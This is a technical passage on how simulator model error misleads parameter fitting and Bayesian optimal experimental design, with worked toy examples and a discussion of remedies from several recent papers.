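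The two results have different causes. Without model error, the problem is that the past data cannot identify θ. Suppose the simulator of the decaying quantity has the correct form, exp(−at) + exp(−bt), and the true rates are a = 1 and b = 0.1. Setting both rates to 0.55 changes the output by no more than 0.002 up to time 0.1, which is too small to detect if the noise is 0.01. At time 2, the wrong rates predict 0.67 instead of 0.95. Observations from later times would reveal the error, so more varied data can solve this problem.

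When a simulator has model error, past data can rule out the parameter value that would forecast well. In the simple machine, forecasting at an effort of 6 requires θ = 0.50, but 91 observations at efforts of 0.1 to 2 typically favour 0.605 over 0.50 by odds of about 80,000 to 1. So even an engineer who keeps every θ that fits the past reasonably well would reject 0.50. Large data sets can cause this problem in oil fields too. According to a summary in JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, the usual Bayesian methods assume that the simulator can match field data to within the measurement error. When it can't, fitting it to a lot of data risks understating the uncertainty of forecasts.

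### What a few new observations can do

A few observations under the new conditions can be worth more than many old ones, if the analyst doesn't simply add them to the old data. Suppose the engineer has 91 observations of the machine at efforts of 0.1 to 2 and adds some at an effort of 6. With a noise standard deviation of 0.25, these are the typical errors in the predicted output at 6:

| New observations | θ fitted to all data equally | θ fitted to the new data alone |
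|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0.64 | – |
| **1** | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| **3** | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| **10** | 0.18 | 0.08 |

A single new observation alone gives a better prediction than all 92 together, because the old data pull θ towards a value that is wrong at an effort of 6. This simulator has only one parameter, so one observation is enough to fit it. A simulator with 12 parameters would need the old data too, and the engineer would have to decide how much weight to give them.

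The new observations also test the old fit. The average of three of them would typically differ from the old prediction by about three times the combined uncertainty, which is strong evidence of an error. The new observations provide much less information about even higher efforts. With θ = 0.50, the simulator predicts 5.0 at an effort of 10, but the machine delivers 4.33.

### Letting an algorithm choose the experiments

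If experiments are expensive, an algorithm can choose the inputs. Bayesian optimal experimental design usually selects the input x with the largest expected information gain,

EIG(x) = average of [log p(y | θ, x) − log p(y | x)].

The average is over parameter values drawn from the current beliefs about θ and the outputs the simulator predicts for them. The gain measures how much the result should reduce uncertainty about θ if the simulator is correct. Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025) point out in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* that the method relies on the model both to choose the experiment and to interpret the result.

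For the simple machine, if the current uncertainty about θ is normal with variance s², the formula becomes

EIG(x) = ½ log(1 + x²s²/σ²).

This is largest at the highest permitted effort, because θ has the greatest effect on the output there. The formula contains no observed outputs, so a bad fit can't change the choice. The algorithm would select the highest effort every time, even if the engineer wanted predictions for low efforts.

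Fitting a straight line to a curve shows how much error this can cause. Tang and colleagues use the curve y = 1 + 2x − 0.5x² and want predictions for inputs spread evenly from −4 to 4. The most informative inputs for a straight line are the two ends of the permitted range. If the algorithm chooses only those, the fitted line approaches −7 + 2x, because the curve is low at both ends. The best line for the inputs of interest is −1.67 + 2x. Excluding noise, the fitted line's mean squared error is 34.1, about six times the best line's 5.7.

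Tang and colleagues used several methods to choose ten experiments each and repeated this 20 times. Choosing experiments only for their information gave larger errors than choosing inputs at random from those of interest. When they fitted a quadratic curve, the correct form, all the methods did about equally well.

One proposed remedy multiplies the information gain by a factor that is larger when the chosen inputs resemble the inputs of interest. This did better than choosing inputs at random or by information gain alone. A second factor favours inputs where the fitted model's error and the best model's error are in the same direction, so that a new observation there should move the fit back towards the truth. The best model is unknown, so the algorithm trains a second function to stand in for it and looks for inputs where that function differs greatly from the fitted model.

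The theorem that justifies this step is doubtful, because the distance between two functions does not give a direction. Suppose the truth is 0, the best model gives 1 and the current fit gives −10. The fit is far from the best model, but its error has the opposite sign to the best model's error. The method may instead work because it places experiments where two plausible fits disagree. Shuttleworth and colleagues suggest something similar for ion channels, choosing the next voltage sequence to be one for which the existing fits differ most in their predictions.

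With both factors, the method also did best at locating sound sources and measuring drug levels in blood, even though its inputs in these experiments resembled the inputs of interest less than any other method's did. But the result depended on the settings. In the drug experiment, for example, the method did worse than random choice when the first factor had little influence. Tang and colleagues leave open how to choose the settings, and an engineer who doesn't know the truth cannot find the best ones by trying them all.

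Barlas and colleagues replace the ordinary posterior with a generalised one, related to the Gibbs posterior, both to choose experiments and to interpret them. In the simple machine, lowering the loss scale η alone would not change which experiment the algorithm chooses, because it has the same effect as assuming more noise. The highest effort would still be the most informative.

In *Optimal experimental design*, Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk (2024) describe an approach in which the analyst plans to fit the ordinary simulator but uses a more realistic model to generate the possible outcomes of each experiment. For example, the engineer could generate outcomes from a machine with friction and choose the efforts at which fitting θx would give the best predictions. Huan and colleagues call remedies that depend on a better model at best a partial solution, because the modeller has to be able to write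 that model.

Researchers don't need a better model to choose experiments at random from the conditions they want to predict. As they collect more observations, the fitted θ approaches the best value for those conditions, whatever the simulator leaves out. Random selection may take more experiments than a well-informed choice would, and it is possible only if someone can already create those conditions.
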